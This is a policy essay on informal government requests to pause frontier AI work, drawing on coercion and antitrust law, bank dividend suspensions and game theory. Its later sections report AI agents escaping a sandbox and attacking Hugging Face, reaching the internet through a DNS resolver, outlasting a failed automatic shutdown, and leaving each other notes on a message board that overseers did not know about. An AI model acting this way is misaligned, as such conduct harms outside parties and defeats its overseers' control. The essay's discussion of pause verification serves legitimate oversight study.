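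Officials argued that the app put officers in danger, and Apple cited safety information from law enforcement. The concern had some basis, because a gunman had fired on an ICE office in Dallas the week before, and the FBI said he had searched for apps that tracked officers. Those searches do not show that ICEBlock helped him.

Apple gave up very little by agreeing, because ICEBlock was a free app that belonged to someone else. When the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping its main drug, the company had every reason to question the evidence. An intermediary such as an app store has much less reason to argue, and officials who approach one can avoid a dispute with the party that knows most about the product. Frontier developers depend on intermediaries too, including app stores and the cloud companies that rent them computing power. (Intermediaries do sometimes decline: Apple and Google left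 DeepSeek's app up after Berlin's regulator reported it.)

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in Washington on 8 December 2025, alleging that they had violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple and threatening to prosecute him. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi* reports his claim that four officials publicly warned him that he was under investigation, after which he dropped plans for an Android version, changed his travel schedule and switched to encrypted communications. The government replies that it made no threat and that Apple had its own reasons to remove the app. On 24 April 2026, the two sides finished their written arguments on whether to dismiss the case. By 16 November, more than 13 months after Apple removed the app, Judge Dabney Friedrich had not ruled.

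A similar case in Chicago went faster. Facebook disabled a group that Kae Rosado ran for reporting ICE sightings, and Apple removed Eyes Up, an app Mark Hodges created for sharing videos of ICE operations. Rosado and Hodges's company sued Bondi and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, on 11 February 2026. Neither Apple nor Facebook is a party to the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for ‘Coercing’ the Suppression of ICE Videos* (2026).

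Judge Jorge Alonso sided with the plaintiffs on 17 April, 65 days after they sued. He reasoned that officials had demanded the removals and hinted that the companies might be prosecuted if they refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 5 May, barred the officials from any action, "formal or informal", to pressure either company over the group or the app. It also required the government's lawyers to send a copy to the people at Apple and Facebook whom officials had contacted. On 12 November the government agreed to make the ban permanent, according to *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, an announcement by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented the plaintiffs.

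That ban protects one Facebook group and one app, but not ICEBlock. It also restrains only the officials, so Apple and Facebook may still keep the group and the app offline. A plaintiff who wins such a case restores the company's freedom to decide, but the company may not bring the product back.

| Test | Pause letters to banks | Removal of ICEBlock |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | The FDIC, but the public could not read the letters until December 2024 | The attorney general, who announced the demand herself |
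| Published reasons | General warnings about crypto; nothing about individual banks | A claim that the app endangered officers |
| Hearing for those affected | Banks could write back; their partners and customers had no role | None for the developer before Apple acted |
| Review by a court | A judge ruled on access to the letters, not on the pauses | Pending for ICEBlock; the makers of Eyes Up won an injunction |
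| End date | None | None |

### What counts as coercion in US law

Both ICE lawsuits rest on a line of Supreme Court decisions about officials who press one private party to silence another. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young readers. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then asked them what they had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. Four publishers sued and won. Although the distributor was formally free to refuse, the Court held that the commission had in practice set up an unconstitutional system of censorship.

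The Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services. The National Rifle Association alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, she had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unlawful coercion if true. Some of the insurance sold to NRA members had been illegal, but the Court held that this did not allow Vullo to use her powers against the group's views.

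Officials can still criticise and persuade. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges commonly consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether anyone mentioned consequences for refusing. A recipient who proves coercion may still get no compensation. In 2025 an appeals court ended the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because it judged that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

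*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes such cases much harder to bring. Two states and five social media users sued over the Biden administration's efforts to get platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they had no *standing*, the right to bring a case. They had not shown that pressure from a particular official had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, or would probably do so again. The platforms had their own rules and had begun enforcing them before much of their contact with officials. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

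The government relies on *Murthy* against Aaron in *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). His best answer is Bondi's announcement, in which she linked her demand directly to Apple's decision. If she had made the same demand without announcing it, he would have had much weaker evidence. *Murthy* thus gives officials a reason to make requests privately, although private requests most need an outside check.

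### When the product is an AI model

These decisions all protect speech, so they help only if the First Amendment would also have stopped the government from ordering the suspension directly. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Other courts have treated computer code as speech while letting the government regulate what the code does. On that reasoning, a request to hold back a model because it can break into computer systems might well be constitutional, though a request made because officials dislike its political answers almost certainly would not be.

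A customer could try ordinary administrative law instead, but it mostly lets people challenge an agency's final decisions, meaning those with legal consequences, and a request has no legal consequences of its own. Even a formal export-control letter like the one Anthropic received is partly shielded from challenge, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual statute on judicial review. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that officials acted wholly outside their powers.

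The developer would have the clearest evidence of what officials had asked for, but it would probably be the last to sue. The distributor in *Bantam Books* left suing to the publishers, Lloyd's left it to the NRA, and Apple left it to Aaron. Lars Noah's point about goodwill also applies, since a developer that sued would risk that goodwill to win back only a few weeks of sales. If it had called the pause voluntary, it would also have to contradict its own press releases.

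That leaves customers, who would face the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. They would have to show that the government's request, rather than the developer's own caution, caused them to lose access. OpenAI's customers might be able to show this, because the company publicly objected to the limits on GPT-5.6 while accepting them. But even the quick decision in Chicago took 65 days, and OpenAI's restricted preview lasted only 13 days. A court would probably rule in time only if the customer asked for an emergency order. A later ruling could still matter to the next developer, if the judge did not dismiss the case as moot once access returned.

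### Japan and South Korea regulate the request itself

American judges have to decide whether an official's request was really an order, while Japan and South Korea accept that officials will make requests and set rules for how they make them.

For decades before Japan passed its Administrative Procedure Act in 1993, ministries steered industries largely through unwritten guidance. The act requires officials who give guidance to stay within their agency's responsibilities and rely on voluntary cooperation, and it bars them from treating anyone worse for refusing. They must make clear what they want, why, and who is responsible. If the recipient of an oral request asks for it in writing, they must normally provide it.

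Two further rules deal with the reserve power. An official who cannot or does not intend to use a power may not make a company comply by hinting that the agency might use it. Since 2015, an official who mentions a power while giving guidance has also had to cite the legal provision and its conditions and explain why they are met. The first rule would forbid much of what Tim Wu defended in *Agency Threats*, including pressure based on a power that the agency only appears to have. The second would still allow a regulator to say, "Pause this or we will order you to", if it could explain why an order would be lawful.

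South Korea's Administrative Procedures Act has similar rules. Officials must use no more guidance than their purpose requires and may not impose it unfairly against the recipient's will. They must identify themselves, put an oral request in writing if the recipient asks, and let the recipient comment on it. They may not penalise a refusal. In both countries, officials who give the same guidance to many companies must normally publish the common points. A request to every frontier developer at once would therefore be harder to keep secret than a request to one.

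On the five tests, these statutes do well at identifying who made the decision. The company gets reasons, though the public may not. South Korea also gives the company a limited hearing. Neither statute requires an end date. The rule against penalties is hard to enforce because a ministry that also grants licences or contracts can usually find another explanation for treating a company badly. Many companies may never ask for a written request, for the same reason that American companies rarely sue.

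Court review is limited because judges in both countries normally review only administrative "dispositions", and guidance is not one. When the official in charge of the DeepSeek case insisted that no disposition had caused the suspension, he was also saying, in effect, that a court had nothing to annul. But Japan's Supreme Court made an important exception in 2005, when it held that a doctor could challenge a prefecture's recommendation as if it were a disposition. The prefecture had recommended that he give up his plan for a new hospital because the area already had enough beds. If he had gone ahead, the authorities would almost certainly have kept the hospital out of public health insurance, and few hospitals in Japan can survive without it.

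A judge who took the same approach to a frontier developer would ask what was likely to happen if the developer refused, and would not need to decide whether an AI model is speech. The developer would still have to bring the case. Neither statute gives customers a written copy or the right to a hearing, so a law modelled on either would need to add at least a public notice for anyone who loses access.

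## Can rival companies be brought to stop together?

Most of the suspensions so far involved one company at a time. A frontier developer that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to rivals that carry on, and the danger may move to them. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's research institute warned a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is". He recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all AI labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

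### The same request to two rivals

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause a risky model. The table gives invented values in millions of dollars, with A's value first. Both do better if both pause than if both continue, because a serious accident would hurt the whole industry.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | 0, 80 |
| **A continues** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

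Company A does better by continuing, whether Company B pauses or not. It gets 80 instead of 60 if B pauses, and 40 instead of 0 if B continues. B is in the same position, so both continue and get 40 each, although each would get 60 if both paused. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a term Axios used in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Suppose a regulator asks both companies to pause, and each expects refusing to cost it $30 million in possible orders, bad publicity and lost goodwill (*pK* + *R* in the formula from the case for asking first).

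| | B pauses | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | 0, 50 |
| **A refuses** | 50, 0 | 10, 10 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses (60 against 50), but still does better by refusing if B refuses (10 against 0). Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so the regulator has to convince each that the other will agree. If refusing cost more than $40 million, both would pause whatever they expected, and if it cost less than $20 million, neither would, even if each were certain that the other would pause.

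The same pressure on A alone would fail. B would continue because nothing has changed for it, and A would expect this and refuse to pause. With $50 million of pressure, A would pause, but B would take A's customers and continue the risky work. A foreign rival that the regulator cannot reach has the same effect.

A joint request can also fail because the companies are unequal. Suppose B is behind, and continuing alone would be worth $110 million to it because it could catch up. After paying the $30 million cost of refusing, B would still have $80 million, more than the $60 million it gets by pausing. B therefore refuses, and so does A. A joint request can also fail if cheating is hard to detect. If B has only a one-in-three chance of being caught when it secretly continues, its expected cost falls to $10 million, and cheating brings it $70 million, more than it gets by pausing.

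### Banks stop paying dividends together

Banks faced a similar problem at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Supervisors wanted them to keep their profits to absorb losses, but a bank that cancelled its dividend while its rivals kept paying might look as if it was in trouble, so each had a reason to keep paying too.

On 27 March 2020, the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked them not to pay dividends for 2019 or 2020 until at least 1 October. The ECB (2020) also asked them not to buy back shares, which is another way of paying shareholders. It expected national regulators to apply the request to smaller banks as they saw fit, and promised to review it after that date.

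The ECB's request on dividends was a non-binding recommendation. A bank that believed it was legally required to pay dividends had to explain why to its supervisors, according to A&O Shearman's *COVID-19* (2020). EU law let the ECB restrict dividends at an individual bank but gave it no clear power to ban them across the sector. The ECB could therefore request more than it could have ordered, and do so much faster.

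The Bank of England was blunter. On 31 March its supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), wrote to the seven largest British deposit-takers after several days of private talks. In its letter to Santander's British bank, the PRA welcomed the company's "consideration" of a suspension until the end of 2020, promised to praise the decision publicly, and asked for an answer by 8pm that day. In its letter to Royal Bank of Scotland, the PRA added that it "stands ready to consider use of our supervisory powers" if the bank did not agree. It attached a draft of its own statement and possible wording for the bank's, both for release at 9pm, and said that it intended to publish the letters.

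This procedure suits the second payoff table very well. All the banks had the same deadline, and none had to announce a suspension hours before its competitors. Publication also made the regulator answerable for its request, whereas the US bank regulator kept its crypto pause letters secret. The PRA (2020) said that the banks had suspended dividends "in response to a request from us".

### What the dividend suspension achieved

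Law360 reported that six British banks (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Royal Bank of Scotland, Santander and Standard Chartered) announced that night and the next morning that they would cancel outstanding 2019 dividends and pay shareholders nothing during 2020. The seventh recipient appears to have been Nationwide, a building society, which has no ordinary shareholders to pay. Nearly all large euro-area banks that had planned dividends held them back, though the ECB did not ask for the return of money already paid.

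ING's *ECB to freeze bank dividends due to Covid-19* (2020) forecast that the European request would keep €30 billion in the banking system, and the ECB's later figures were close to that. The press estimated roughly £8 billion for the British banks.

Shareholders disliked it. HSBC's shares fell by more than 9% in Hong Kong on 1 April, though markets were falling generally that day. A 2021 article in the ECB's *Macroprudential Bulletin* examined share prices around the announcement and concluded that the recommendation had lowered the value of euro area banks.

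Two central bank studies found that holding back dividends helped borrowers. In a 2023 ECB working paper, Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza used loan-by-loan records from the euro area's credit register to compare banks that had cancelled planned dividends with banks that had not planned any, before and after the recommendation. They found that the first group went on to lend more to companies. Martínez-Miera and Vegas of the Bank of Spain used Spanish loan records similarly and reached a similar conclusion. Comparing different banks' loans to the same borrower helps rule out differences in demand. It cannot fully rule out that the banks planning dividends were healthier to begin with, and governments were guaranteeing many loans at the time. Both central banks were also judging a policy that they or their colleagues had made.

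The restrictions lasted longer than the first request suggested. In July 2020 the ECB extended its recommendation to January 2021 (Agence Europe, *ECB extends its recommendation to banks not to pay dividends*). The same day, the PRA (2020) described payouts to shareholders as an important and necessary part of the banking system. Both regulators allowed limited dividends from December 2020. The PRA dropped its limits in July 2021, and the ECB let its limits lapse at the end of September, 18 months after the original request.

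Strong banks had the best reason to complain. The Corner's *ECB's Extended No-Dividend Recommendation* warned that a blanket ban on dividends could raise banks' cost of capital if it went on too long, especially for banks that already had plenty of capital. A uniform request hides which banks are weak, but it burdens those that could safely have paid dividends.

### Would it work on AI developers?

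A joint suspension would be easier to arrange in AI than in the dividend case in one respect, because fewer companies would have to agree. The ECB needed more than 100 banks to cooperate, while an AI regulator would have to approach only a handful of frontier developers, perhaps fewer than the seven recipients of the British letters.

But banks gave up much less than developers would. A bank that cancels its dividend keeps the money, and its shareholders still own the bank. A developer that withdraws a model loses sales it may never recover, and time that rivals can use to improve theirs. The banks' *C* in the formula was already small, and it shrank further once everyone was cancelling. I doubt seven banks would have agreed by nine o'clock if the PRA had asked them to stop lending for six weeks.

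Foreign competition would also matter more for AI developers than it did for banks. European banks that suspended dividends in the spring of 2020 lost little business to American banks that kept paying them, because paying shareholders does not attract borrowers. But an AI model that stays on sale in another country competes directly with one that its developer has withdrawn. Employees of leading AI labs acknowledged the wider problem in a July 2026 letter quoted by Fortune (2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

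The differences between developers would make it hard even to write the request. Every bank understood what it meant to cancel a dividend. If a regulator asked every developer to pause its newest model for six weeks, one might lose its main source of income while another had nothing due for release. A pause triggered by a dangerous ability would be fairer, but it would stop only the leaders and give the others time to catch up. The leaders would have to trust that the same rule would stop their rivals once their rivals' models had that ability.

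The banks also answered to one supervisor with power over every part of their business, while frontier developers have no such supervisor in Washington. The two restrictions of June 2026 overlapped for about five days, from 26 June to 1 July, when neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest model was open to the public. This was the closest the government came to a simultaneous pause, and nobody seems to have planned it as one.

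A regulator could copy the British procedure more easily than it could match the British supervisor's power. It could send every developer the same text, set one deadline and publish all the answers together. The closest AI precedent for asking a whole group is the set of commitments on private messages that Ireland's regulator announced in December 2026. Outsiders don't know whether the regulator approached the companies at the same time or whether any company's answer depended on another's.

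The central banks could count the money retained and trace loans, but it would be harder to tell whether an AI pause had been worthwhile. Its benefit may be an accident that never happens, or a flaw that engineers find because they had more time. A regulator could count the flaws found and fixed, but it would have no comparable group of developers to show what would have happened without the pause. That makes it harder to persuade a developer to bear the cost and to defend an extension.

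### Why rivals cannot simply agree to pause

In the United States, developers who agreed among themselves to pause, without a regulator, would risk breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning that they do not consider any justification, and an agreement to limit output is a classic example. Felstead points out that a joint pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

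Safety might not be a defence even if a judge weighed the pause's merits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers who had banned competitive bidding argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a judge might be more lenient in a case about frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the companies. But a developer's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who would not be bound by a federal promise of leniency.

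The best-known plan for a joint pause is "Coordinated Pausing" (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. As Felstead describes it, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and the other developers would receive a warning. Those developers would then pause work on similar models while someone investigated the danger and found ways to reduce it. Work would resume once the models met safety thresholds set in advance.

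The warning to rivals makes this plan attractive in the payoff table. A developer that found a dangerous ability would know that its competitors had to stop too, so reporting the discovery would put it at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone. It would still have some reason to delay the report, particularly if it was about to launch.

Felstead finds that the legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little assurance that others will stop. A formal pausing agreement gives that assurance but carries the greatest risk. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.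 The commitments, warnings and penalties that would make a pause work are also the best evidence that competitors made an agreement.

### Would separate requests avoid the problem?

If a regulator wrote to each developer and each decided alone, a plaintiff would have to find an agreement somewhere in the replies. The British letters are a good model for this, since each bank answered the regulator and none had to promise its competitors anything. (Dividends were an easier case anyway, because a bank that cancels one is not withholding a product from its customers.)

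Separate letters would not entirely remove the antitrust risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors and named all eight on each letter. Nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other, but the Supreme Court still upheld a finding of conspiracy because each knew that the plan needed the others and went along with it. A judge would probably be more lenient with a safety regulator than with a cinema chain seeking higher ticket prices. But a developer that replied "yes, if the others do", as the payoff table suggests it would, would be giving a future plaintiff useful evidence.

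Official encouragement does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not used the formal procedure Congress had set out for obtaining it.

Congress later created another such procedure in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Congress wrote the section largely to help companies produce more in an emergency, so an agreement to produce less would fit it awkwardly.

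As Felstead notes, companies that obey a binding legal mandate are not conspiring, so a law requiring a pause at set capability thresholds would mostly remove the antitrust problem. An informal request would only reduce it. A regulator making such a request could lower the risk by giving its own reasons to each developer, collecting the answers separately, and keeping the developers from meeting until all had replied. Antitrust agencies could also help by issuing guidance. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed safe harbours, conditions under which companies could cooperate on safety without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have since opened a joint inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors.

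### The exchange of September 2026

These legal questions became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that summer that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

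Amodei asked for slower progress but did not want a halt to training. His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The third step was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

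Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favourably. Constantin noted that Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver and that there was nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent.

President Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one. Stanciuc (2026) reports that he told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force.

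David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier. He wrote that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to "agree not to build it". But he said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, the rules that make companies pay for harm their products cause.

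Within days, on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in California, claiming that the companies had agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, writes that the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements, saying that they "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They cite Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the confirmation by OpenAI's policy chief that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

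Public support for a slowdown is not a binding agreement, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show what each company promised to do. Their complaint still suggests that companies would face less legal risk by acting through government. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs stress that no agency had compelled the slowdown, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

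### The argument against a waiver

There is a serious case for Sacks's view, though he argued it in only a few combative lines. No law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train a larger model next month, so neither needs anyone's permission to wait. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) makes this point in its title. The objection that a careful company would fall behind is weakest for the company in front, which, as Karpf observed, was Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed training on their own, without a waiver, though Lotz reports that both acknowledge the competitive disadvantage.

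An antitrust waiver would let the market leaders discuss how fast to improve their products, which would be valuable to any companies with a lead to protect, whatever their motives. They could save money on research and keep prices up, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether they were delaying for safety or for profit. If the companies also obtained rules that newcomers could not afford to follow, they would be protected from new competitors as well as from each other. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both the waiver and the rules at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

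Left-wing critics of big companies agree with him on this point. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption. By Stan's account, Amodei's essay asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. A narrow waiver would be less dangerous, but somebody would still have to police what the companies talked about.

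Liability could in principle replace an agreement to pause. If each developer expected to pay for the harm its model caused, continuing would be worth less to it whatever its rivals did. In the first payoff table, an expected liability of more than $40 million for continuing would make both companies pause, even if they never spoke and nobody asked them to.

The argument from liability is weaker for the largest risks. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond that amount, and courts award damages only after the harm. Victims of a cyberattack may also be unable to prove which model the attackers used. The argument that companies can slow down alone has limits too. A company with a clear lead can wait a few weeks and stay ahead, but it will be much less willing to wait once a rival has nearly caught up, which may be when a pause matters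 most.

Sacks has good grounds for saying that the companies do not need a general exemption to pause. A government could write to each developer separately, as the PRA wrote to the banks, and take responsibility for the request. But because the president opposed a general slowdown, officials in Washington were unlikely to send letters asking for one.

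## Could a request stop training, and not only a release?

Regulators have already asked companies to stop some training. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' posts, and took X to court to make it give up one batch of such posts. Both cases concerned particular data, so Meta could keep training its models on everything else, and nobody needed to check whether its chips were idle. A developer pausing for safety would have to stop the computation, whatever data it used.

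### Much of training is use

Developers start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Later they apply *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the developer adjusts it to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the computation in RL goes into the attempts. Running a model to get output is called *inference*, and it looks much the same on the chips whether the model is answering a customer, taking a test or attempting tasks during RL.

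A request to "stop training" could miss much of what worried officials in the summer of 2026. An agent under test can break into another organisation's systems even if nobody is updating the model. Developers also use finished models to build new ones, so a company could stop every update to its newest model and still use that model to write code for the next one.

Even specialist reporters mix up the kinds of pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was holding back the release of its latest model. But Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next one. Anthropic had separately tried the other two kinds of pause, postponing some releases until its filters against misuse improved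 and limiting its own use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

### Three training pauses that labs began themselves

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from a *sandbox*, the closed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July.

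OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could resume. It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn dates that pause to late July. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules.

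The new safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent doing a search task found it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It said it would not resume until it had confirmed the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others.

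Anthropic's delay, announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

| | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities | An agent's unauthorised internet access | No incident; the company wanted tighter security for its model files and better-behaved models |
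| What stopped | RL on the latest models meant for release, the largest planned RL run and many Astra jobs | Training and testing of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products | Apparently customer products and work on weaker models | Other research and development |
| Length | Two weeks for RL on models meant for release; the largest run and many Astra jobs were still on hold on 18 August | 20 September to 1 October | At least six weeks, from November to January |
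| Outside check on the pause | None announced | None announced | None announced, though outside evaluators work inside the company |
| Government request | None known | None known | None known |

OpenAI's two pauses show that a frontier developer can stop large training runs at short notice and restart them, but also that the stop can fail. In September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In November, OpenAI said it could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. That figure does not include the time people take to decide to give the instruction.

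The pauses are much weaker evidence that a developer would stop because an official asked. Each company chose the scope and length of its own pause and agreed with the reason for it. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also promised in its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, to pause development of a model that reached the critical threshold. Official pressure may still have played some part, since the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI about the July attack by the end of that month.

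Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence about the delay itself, but investors evidently did not treat it as a disaster.

### Did Anthropic gain six weeks or three days?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

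This estimate mainly assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues. Staff waiting to start a large run can look for ways to make it more efficient and use the idle chips for experiments, so the company presumably recovers most of the lost time. The estimate also depends on how much AI will speed up AI research, which nobody can yet measure well.

Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop better ones. He estimates that if the company kept to this rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the wait would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

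Amodei's essay came out the day before Lifland's estimate and does not answer it. But Amodei meant the ground Anthropic would lose to competitors, while Lifland meant the date when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland's estimate also leaves out any progress Anthropic's security and alignment staff make in those six weeks, which was the purpose of the delay.

A regulator should therefore decide what it wants a pause to achieve. Stopping one kind of run for two weeks may be enough if the aim is to get a developer to repair a faulty sandbox. To delay dangerous capabilities, the regulator has to ask the developer to stop research and internal use as well, which would be far harder for the developer to accept.

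### What would prove that training had stopped?

Outsiders have had to take all three pauses largely on trust. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and announced the delay on the last day of that month, so part of the delay had probably passed before the public heard about it. Rival developers would want better proof than an announcement. A proposal for a joint international pause, summarised by Fudan University, depends on effective verification.

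*Job records* are the best place to start. A scheduler program assigns each job to particular chips and logs who started it and how long it ran. Inspectors can compare this log with the developer's *checkpoints*, which are copies of a model saved during training. If the newest checkpoint is older than the pause, the developer has probably not trained that model since. But the developer keeps these records and could delete a checkpoint or mislabel a job. The records may also leave out work on other companies' machines. In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because a testing company had misconfigured its environment, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

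*Computing and power use* are harder to fake. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, which can cause regular swings in a data centre's electricity demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of it is inference.

Inspectors could instead try to account for every hour of chip time. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion useful operations a second, and its records account for 99% of their use over 30 days. The missing 1% is 720,000 chip-hours, or about 10^24 operations. That is far too little to pretrain a frontier model, but it could be enough for a useful round of RL on an existing one. The calculation also leaves out any chips the inspectors do not know about.

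Staff testimony can reveal what a job was for. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that Anthropic invited in, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reported. But many employees know only their own projects, and those who own shares have a reason to protect the company. Employees also cannot report what they have not noticed. Forlini reports that for months before the July attack, OpenAI's agents left each other notes on a message board that employees did not know about.

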